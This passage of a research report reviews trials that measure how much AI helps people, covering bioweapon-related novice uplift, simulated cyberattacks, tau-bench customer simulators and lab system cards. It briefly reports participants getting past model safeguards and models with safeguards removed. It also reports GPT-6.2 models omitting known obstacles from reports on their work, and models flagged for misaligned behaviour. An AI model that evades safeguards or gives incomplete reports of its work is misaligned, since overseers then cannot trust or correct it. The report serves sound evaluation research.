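Researchers outside the labs have run larger trials, and the results depend heavily on the task. The largest gains came when novices answered benchmark questions. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, gave 57 people with little biology experience questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks. Some participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet.

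AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

The gain is still large, and it is consistent with earlier benchmark results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions, the best model had outscored 94% of expert virologists. In the trial, novices scored 28% on that test with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so novices who took longer may have had an advantage.

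As in ChatBench, people with AI often did worse than the model did alone. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. Novices with AI beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but this exception is doubtful because a few participants had found the questions online.

Safeguards did little to slow people down. About 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past them.

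### Small gains at the laboratory bench

Doing an experiment is harder than answering questions about it. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested whether AI could help with the practical work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With four successes among ten people, chance alone would favour the AI group by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

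The pilot was more useful for finding practical problems. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could process video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups. They recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, so that there is room to detect uplift.

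Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial with a task that proved too hard for almost everyone. They gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, four hours of training in using AI and then assigned them to groups. Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to complete tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. Half had leading models with safety filters turned off.

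Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), too few to show whether AI affects completion. AI may have helped with individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. Using a statistical model chosen after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

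Models had beaten experts on written tests of the same kind of work, so those benchmarks were poor predictors of how much the models would help people in the trial. Both groups, with and without AI, rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because a video can show how to hold a pipette. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to believe it was helping less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

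### Hacking with and without AI

Computer attacks need no manual skill, so AI might help more with them. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test this. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues report on 157 people who attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks. Half had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

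Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first few questions, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them enough basic skill and motivation to keep going. The laboratory trial had a similar result, with people using AI getting further but not finishing more often.

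Half of the participants with AI access had requests refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested models with their safeguards on. This is closer to what the public can use, but the results may understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

Industry reports had described models as increasingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but the trial found little sign that this was helping less skilled attackers. These results were already dated when RAND published them in May 2026. In April, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems by itself, which suggests that a novice might need to do little more than ask the model.

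### What practitioners find difficult

The 16 practitioners interviewed for Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, had worked on 16 trials, with a median of 110 participants. They described nine kinds of problem and proposed nine remedies. These are the main ones for misuse trials:

| Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the model during the study | Developers keep a fixed version available until the study ends |
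| People in the control group use AI | Restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty in which people can admit to it afterwards |
| Some participants are much better at using AI than others | Training for everyone, and a balance of skill levels between groups |
| Participants know whether they have AI, which may affect their effort | Graders who don't know which group the work came from |
| The task covers only one route to causing harm | Shared libraries of tasks that experts have checked |
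| Researchers withhold methods or results | Full details for vetted readers and a summary for the public |

Several of these problems arose in the trials above. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the study by Zhang and colleagues, who added it to the available models. Only 11% of participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the control group's laptops, but four of the 76 people still reported using AI to study. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

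Fixing one problem in an uplift trial can make another worse. Paying people for good results makes them try as hard as a real attacker might, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Using the same model version throughout removes a source of variation, but developers may have replaced that version by the time the results are ready.

Secrecy is harder for outsiders to fix. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 trials, because of security or commercial concerns. One interviewee complained that readers of system cards often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week. Only one person from an AI company agreed to an interview, so Paskov and colleagues could learn little about how labs run their own trials.

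The practitioners also warned about misinterpreting the results. A trial measures how much a model helps today's users, but a lab deciding whether to release the model needs to know what people might do with it after a few years of practice. Finding no uplift on one route to a weapon also doesn't rule out uplift on another.

### The case for making trials standard

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that labs should measure harmful uplift as routinely as they report benchmark scores. They want every trial to score the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, and every system card to report these scores with confidence intervals. They also want researchers to register their plans in advance with a national AI safety institute, which could keep dangerous details private.

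Their main statistical argument is that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as U = 5, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The usual approximation for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [H(1 − H) + P(1 − P)] / (P − H)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the standard 5% significance level and the 1.645 to the 95% chance of detection. If H is 6.6%, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, detecting a fivefold increase takes about 53 people per group, and detecting a doubling takes about 526. Anthropic's groups of 6 to 12 are much smaller, though its detailed scores provide more information per person than a pass or fail.

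Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They would require researchers to show that any uplift is below a limit set in advance. For the core tasks in the laboratory trial, the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. That is good evidence against a fivefold increase for those novices and models, but it does not rule out a doubling.

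Researchers disagree about how strict the statistical tests should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which sets out 33 guidelines, recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims that AI caused an effect. This would raise the number of people needed by about half. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense in these trials, and would rather record in detail where participants succeed and fail. The stricter standard is better suited to research that others will build on, but a lab that waits for that much certainty before adding safeguards could end up ignoring a real danger.

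Cost and speed are harder objections, since a large trial can take months and labs release models more often than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

predicted U = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + ...

The β values are weights estimated from earlier trials. Labs would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction was worrying. The laboratory trial is a reason for caution, because people got much less help than benchmark scores had suggested. Estimating the weights would also take many comparable trials, and the review lists only nine. Four of those have no reported sample size, and only OpenAI's has public data.

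## Simulated users in place of people

Many evaluations use simulated users to avoid the cost and delay of recruiting people. The best-known example is tau-bench, which simulates shop and airline customers. In 2026, researchers had real people play the customers and found that most simulated customers were easier to serve.

### One tau-bench task

Sierra, a company that makes AI agents for customer service, released tau-bench in June 2024. An agent here is a language model that can also take actions with software tools, such as looking up an order. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wanted to test whether agents could deal with customers while following a company's rules. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, reproduce the instructions for one of the retail tasks, which works like this:

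1. The simulator receives hidden instructions. It is Yusuf Rossi, ZIP code 19122, and wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no keyboard is clicky, full-size and backlit in colour, Rossi would rather exchange only the thermostat.
2. The agent receives the shop's policy and a set of tools, but not Rossi's instructions.
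3. The two models exchange messages. The simulator has standing orders to reveal information gradually and not to make anything up.
4. Between messages, the agent uses its tools. It might find Rossi's account, open the order and list the keyboards in stock, which only reads the shop's database. Making the exchange changes the database. The simulator sees only the agent's messages.
5. When the simulator judges that its goal is satisfied, it sends a stop marker.
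6. Software compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. The reward is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the shop has no keyboard with all three features. The correct database then shows a new thermostat and the old keyboard. If the agent offers a keyboard without a backlight and the simulator wrongly accepts it, the agent scores 0 even though the mistake was partly the simulator's.

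Tau-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. Sierra found that agents based on models such as GPT-4 succeeded on fewer than 50% of tasks, and completed only about 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, the agents would have completed only about 0.4% of tasks all eight times. They must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and usually failed others.

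### Why the format suits labs

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have tools too. The simulated customer has a mock phone with 30 functions, such as turning off airplane mode, and the agent has to explain which ones to use. Limiting what the customer can do also made the simulator more reliable: the simulator made errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail. The maintainers named a later version τ³-bench in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

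Barres and colleagues also tested the agent without a customer, letting it operate the phone itself, and success rates were about 20 percentage points higher. In ChatBench, GPT-4o also usually did better alone than with real users.

Several labs have reported scores on these tests when releasing models. Anthropic published tau-bench results for its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, OpenAI published tau²-bench results for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google did the same for Gemini 3 Pro that November.

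For a lab, the test is almost as convenient as a static benchmark. A script can run every conversation on the day a model is ready, and readers can compare the resulting percentage with other models' scores. Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* emphasises that every completed task changes the simulated system in a way software can check, so nobody has to grade the conversation.

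Simulated customers are also cheap. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured the cost of seven, which ranged from 0.6 to 18 cents per conversation. Playing the customer in all 375 of its tasks therefore cost about $2 to $69, not counting the cost of the agent.

### Real people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tau-bench tasks, with three people per task. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

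The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest simulated customer.

To measure how closely each simulator resembled people, Zhou and colleagues created the User-Sim Index (USI), which averages six scores out of 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) / 6

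- **D1** is communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages.
- **D2** is how much information the customer gives, and how early.
- **D3** is clarification, including how often the customer asks questions or sounds unsure.
- **D4** is reaction to errors, such as showing frustration or trying another approach.
- **ECE**, or expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, on tasks of similar difficulty.
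- **Eval** is how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

D1 to D4 each average the scores for several behaviours. A behaviour's score is twice the smaller of the model's and people's values, divided by the sum of the two, times 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100 = 48 for politeness.

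| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information (D2) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification (D3) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors (D4) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Task outcomes, (1 − ECE) × 100 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
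| **USI** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **62.0** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest USI of the 31 simulators. People scored 92.7 instead of 100 because the researchers compared groups of participants with one another, and the groups differed slightly.

Communication style accounts for about 42% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. Some features of style, such as how often a customer types a dash, probably make little difference to an agent. A simulator can sound unlike a person and still give roughly the right success rates. GPT-4o did very badly on style, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by only 9.6 points on average, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people.

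### Polite, patient and quick to finish

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed short fragments, had trouble getting the agent to find the account, and wasn't sure which order to return. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote in polite, complete sentences and finished in three.

In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The human participant bluntly repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised and asked for help finding the right one, but still told the agent to add three bags to the wrong booking.

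These examples match the averages. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, who were more likely to complain. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that tau-bench instructs its simulator to stop only when its goal is met, whereas real shoppers can leave without buying anything.

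Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode". But the participants may also have made the tasks harder than real customers would. They worked from a description of somebody else's order, while a person returning their own air purifier would usually know which one it was. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulator, and found that the customer was mainly responsible for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with the simulator. Real customers make mistakes too, but neither study can show whether they make as many as these participants did.

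Simulators also rated the agent more favorably than people did. When asked whether the agent seemed human ("no", "partially" or "yes"), GPT-5.1 gave answers that averaged 1.11 steps higher than people's. It was also more willing to use the agent again, but slightly less likely than people to say that the agent had completed the task.

Tau-bench's automatic reward didn't match people's opinions either. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that scored 1. A single 0 or 1 can't show whether the agent completed the task, did only part of it, or correctly refused a request that company policy forbids. Later audits also found errors in tau-bench's tasks and rewards.

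### Different simulators and different people

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer. Across the 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may have been better at simulating a customer, or the tasks may have been in its training data.

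The researchers then had people in four countries do 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to those it had completed in all five. This selection set the agent's average success rate with the simulated customer at 50%.

| Customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated (GPT-4o) | 50.0% |
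| United States, all participants | 45.2% |
| United States, speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% |
| United States, speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% |

The simulator's average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, although the AAVE figure comes from only 22 people. All the Standard American English speakers recruited were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black. The researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but they can't be sure that dialect itself caused the difference. The differences between countries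 were not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. The way they chose the tasks may explain part of this gap. An agent with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%), so some of the "0%" tasks probably had a true success rate above zero with the simulator.

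Giving the simulator a name and a city from a participant's country didn't reliably bring its results closer to those of real participants. The match improved for India, worsened for Kenya, and hardly changed for Nigeria.

### Simulators that break their own instructions

Jain and Sandhu tested whether simulators follow the benchmark's instructions, a more basic requirement than realism. They used 375 tasks from the telecom, airline, retail and banking parts of the current benchmark. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's instructions into a checklist of about six items and then graded the conversations against it. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulator passed every item.

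The seven simulators scored between 60% and 86%. The agent was always GPT-5.5, but its average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which simulator played the customer. That 15.2-point gap is large enough to be mistaken for a difference between two models. The simulator had broken at least one of its instructions in 24.4% of the successful conversations.

The most common fault was giving information too early. One simulated telecom customer opened with a name and phone number before the agent asked for either. In successful conversations, giving information early saved the agent about one tool call on average. Success rates were about 4 points lower when it happened, though they were higher for some simulators and types of task.

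That result casts doubt on part of the "easy mode" explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that simulators raise success rates partly by volunteering information, but Jain and Sandhu found no consistent benefit from this. Neither study varied only how much the same simulator revealed, so the question is still open. Simulators' patience, or their making fewer mistakes than people, may matter more.

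Simulators abandoned or changed their goal less often than they disclosed information early (134 cases compared with 480), but this lowered the agent's success rate much more, by about 51 points.

A high fidelity score doesn't mean a simulator is realistic. The checklist counts it as a fault when the simulator starts by giving its name and number, though many real callers do this. The grading also misses faults. Software found 54 telecom conversations in which the simulator had not taken a required action on its phone, yet 23 of them passed every item on the checklist.

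### Teaching a simulator to make mistakes

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get frustrated when things went wrong. On 50 tasks, its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as they intended, but it sounded unsure about twice as often as people did. It also used dashes in 73% of its messages, up from 59%, while people used them in 1.7%.

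Another approach is to train a model on what real users write. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that AI assistants score substantially lower when tested with such models, and treats this as a sign of greater realism. The lower scores could also mean that the simulator imitates users poorly. Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8B, a model built to imitate users, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

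Chang and colleagues had more success by training a simulator for one kind of task. They trained GPT-4o on real ChatBench conversations about 237 questions to produce each message the person had sent, and then the answer the person had chosen, right or wrong. The trained simulator then held ten conversations about each of 159 new questions. The table shows, as a correlation, how well three methods predicted which questions real people would get right with each model's help.

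| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Model alone, free-text answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Training raised the correlation by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama. Before training, the simulator greatly overestimated how well people would do because it didn't make their mistakes.

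The last row shows that testing the model alone, with no simulated user, predicted people's results better than the untrained simulator did. For Llama, it did almost as well as the trained simulator, which makes the gain from training less impressive. The training conversations came from people using the same two models, so the study doesn't show whether the simulator could predict how people would do with a new model, which is what a lab would need it for.

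### Which conclusions still need people

Simulated users are most useful for tests that developers need to repeat. A team that changes its agent can run the same tasks with the same simulator and see whether anything has broken. It can also try far more combinations than it could with human participants. Zhou and colleagues, for example, collected 495 conversations with people and more than 5,000 with simulators.

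Labs mainly use tau-bench to compare models. The comparisons with people described above didn't test that use, because the participants in each study worked with only one agent. If simulators make every agent look better by the same amount, the ranking will still be right. It could be wrong if, for example, an agent that struggles with angry customers gains more from a patient simulator than other agents do.

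Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a team from UCLA and Arena, did examine rankings in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They had six simulators replay 351 real work sessions in which people had used agents to build things such as web apps and games. The simulator that behaved most like the original users did not produce the ranking of agents closest to the reference ranking. A lab that chooses a simulator for its realism could therefore get a worse ranking.

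The same team planted ten faults in simulators, such as favouring one agent or approving broken work, to see whether existing measures would detect them. Measures adapted from the User-Sim Index study detected none. The index compares average behaviour, so it can miss a simulator that sounds normal but pursues the wrong goal. The team's own measures detected all ten, though the team had also designed the faults.

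The User-Sim Index paper recommends comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking stays the same. That would cost much less than testing every agent on every task with people. Researchers still need to test agents with people to find out how often an agent will succeed with real customers, how satisfied those customers will be, and whether it works equally well for different groups. Tau-bench can't measure uplift, because it has no score for customers who try to solve the problem without the agent.

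## What frontier labs report about people using their models

Anthropic and OpenAI involve people in some of the tests they publish with a new model, mostly to look for dangerous abilities and faults. To assess models on ordinary work, they rely largely on benchmarks, staff estimates and customers' impressions. Labs have also run trials that compare people with and without AI. These trials are separate research projects, and each has its own task and usually tests a single model.

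### People in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It also pays crowd workers to choose between answers and try to provoke bad behaviour, but their job is to help improve the model.

Experts in chemical and biological defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model, then rated how much it had helped. A 0 meant it helped no more than a textbook or a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic calls this rating "uplift", but it is an expert's opinion, not a difference between the scores of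 people with and without the model.

In the same tests, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried the errors forward. In the crop-disease exercise, for example, specialists noticed that combining certain resistance genes had a drawback the model had not flagged. A test of the model alone could record the omission, but not which users would notice it.

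In other tests, people worked without the model. Dyno Therapeutics has given an RNA design challenge to 57 people since 2018, and Anthropic compares the model's results with theirs. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Neither comparison includes a score for people working with the model. Zhang and colleagues' trial did score people using AI on the virology test, but those people were novices using models from 2025.

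Anthropic also tested how well the model could run an influence campaign aimed at simulated people. A version without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets weren't human.

Google had tested whether an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, could manipulate real people. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model influenced participants more than a non-AI comparison did, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The test compared successive models, though it measured a harm.

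The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's September card covers ordinary work, but none of its headings mention a test with live users. It lists six benchmarks under "real-world professional tasks", including one for legal work and GDPval-AA v2, which is based on OpenAI's GDPval. For the original GDPval, OpenAI had professionals write tasks from their own jobs and compare the models' finished work with a human expert's, but people didn't use the models to complete the tasks.

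### Teams, surveys and estimates of time saved

The November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 includes another exercise with teams. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog review (Mowshowitz, 2026), quotes the exercise's main results. Participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

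At eight hours a day, 15 working days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times as long as the teams had. But this compares a real time limit with a guess. The estimate also depends heavily on the task. Graders of the crop exercise for Fable 5 had put the time without AI at 72.5 days, and the drop to 15 doesn't mean that the newer model helps less.

Most participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model: 13 of 16 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Such opinions can be wrong, as METR's developer trial showed. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans were far from ready to use. Teams had trouble with the product and its tools as well as the model, which supports Lee and colleagues' view in HALIE that people use a whole system rather than a model alone.

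This exercise is the closest Anthropic's cards come to a recurring test of people working with a model. But it is meant to assess biological risk, and changes to the scenario make it hard to compare releases.

Anthropic also considers in its cards how much AI speeds up its own research. One of its risk thresholds is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of its AI progress. This resembles uplift for useful work, but for a whole company instead of one person. Mowshowitz reports that METR put the speedup at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the threshold.

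For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees how much the model increased their productivity in ordinary work. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, but nobody measured the work itself. Every part of Anthropic uses AI, so any figure for how much AI speeds up research there requires an estimate of how fast the research would have gone without it.

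METR (2026) also relied partly on Anthropic's staff for its pre-release review of Mythos 5.2. It tested the model directly and used an interview with a researcher and Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire. METR concluded that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be verified. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

Launch announcements select more favourable user experiences. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), testers report that the models communicate more clearly than earlier versions. Anthropic also credits the models with helping engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Calling the work infeasible without the model is the same kind of judgement that the exercise's participants made.

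### People in OpenAI's release documents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) that uses cases flagged by users. This keeps the test close to problems people meet, but users can flag only the errors they notice. Potts and Sudhof's study of ChatGPT conversations suggests that many failures draw no complaint.

The card's mental health tests use simulated adversarial users. Its general health test, HealthBench, includes 5,000 conversations. A language model scores each new model's replies using criteria that 262 physicians helped OpenAI write. The test therefore reflects physicians' judgement, but no patient or doctor uses the model being scored.

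OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its programming tool. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, Sol. Real tasks make the simulation more realistic than invented prompts would, but it measures the model's misbehaviour, not whether the staff who set the tasks would have worked better with Astra.

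OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among OpenAI's main findings that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions affect people who rely on the report instead of checking the work. Researchers would have to give such reports to real users to find out how often users would miss the omissions.

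OpenAI also classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reached this level if its impact equaled that of giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. As with Anthropic's threshold, a direct test would compare researchers' output with and without the model.

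The speeds in the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra are the model's own, not those of people working with it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who leaves the model running may save no working time when it finishes sooner, while one who has to redo failed tasks may benefit more from the higher score. The announcement also quotes the company behind Devin, a coding agent, as saying that Astra made Devin's testing videos easier to follow.

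The main uses of people in these documents are:

| Model | Test | Role of people | What the lab reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Biological and chemical red-teaming | Adversaries and partners | Experts' ratings of the model's help |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Crop-disease exercise | Partners | Graders' scores for teams that all used the model |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | RNA design | Comparison group without AI | Human-alone and AI-alone results |
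| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Bacteriophage and rare-earth exercises | Partners | Graders' scores and estimates of time saved |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hallucinations in flagged cases | Users whose complaints supply the cases | The model's performance |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mental health conversations | Simulated users only | The model's performance |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation of Codex work | Staff whose work supplies the tasks | Flags for misaligned behaviour |

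None of the tests in the table compares people with and without the model on ordinary work.

Published reviews of labs' reporting don't count such comparisons either. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 evaluations published afterwards. They found that developers' own reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined for bias and environmental impact. Their categories covered subjects such as privacy and labour practices, not how well people do with a model. Simula compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but it assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards were.

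### A clinic, a coding course and a maths tutor

Labs have measured real users more carefully in separate studies. OpenAI worked with Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, on *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). A tool based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible safety problem that the clinician had to review before continuing.

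The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These reductions are relative, so clinicians with the tool would make 84 diagnostic errors for every 100 made without it.

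The study found uplift in ordinary work with real patients. The tool also avoided one difficulty in the Oxford medical trial, because it read the clinician's notes and didn't depend on someone asking the right question. But the study didn't score the AI alone, so it can't show synergy. The reviewers worked from records, so some of the improvement could reflect fuller notes. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the groups.

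Because installing the tool was not enough, Penda also had colleagues encourage clinicians to use it and tracked how the clinicians responded to its warnings. The result therefore depends on GPT-4o, the software, and the way Penda introduced it.

Anthropic's best-known trial of this kind tested what people learn while using AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

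Developers with the AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. They averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need when they check what an AI has written.

A pair score would not have shown this drawback, because it measures only people's work while they have the model. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter, since those who asked it to explain ideas scored much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But these groups were small and people chose their own approach, so stronger learners may simply have asked more questions. People also took the quiz straight after the work, so the trial can't show how much either group remembered months later.

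Google and the education company Eedi ran a trial that measured learning in schools. In the trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 pupils at five British secondary schools received help with mathematics through online chat. Some chatted with a human tutor. For others, Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages, and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with little or no editing.

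Pupils helped by LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, 5.5 percentage points more than the 60.7% solved by pupils with a human tutor alone. Nobody tested LearnLM without supervision, so it is unclear how much the tutors' checking contributed. Google and Eedi describe the trial as exploratory, and it was small for measuring a difference of this size.

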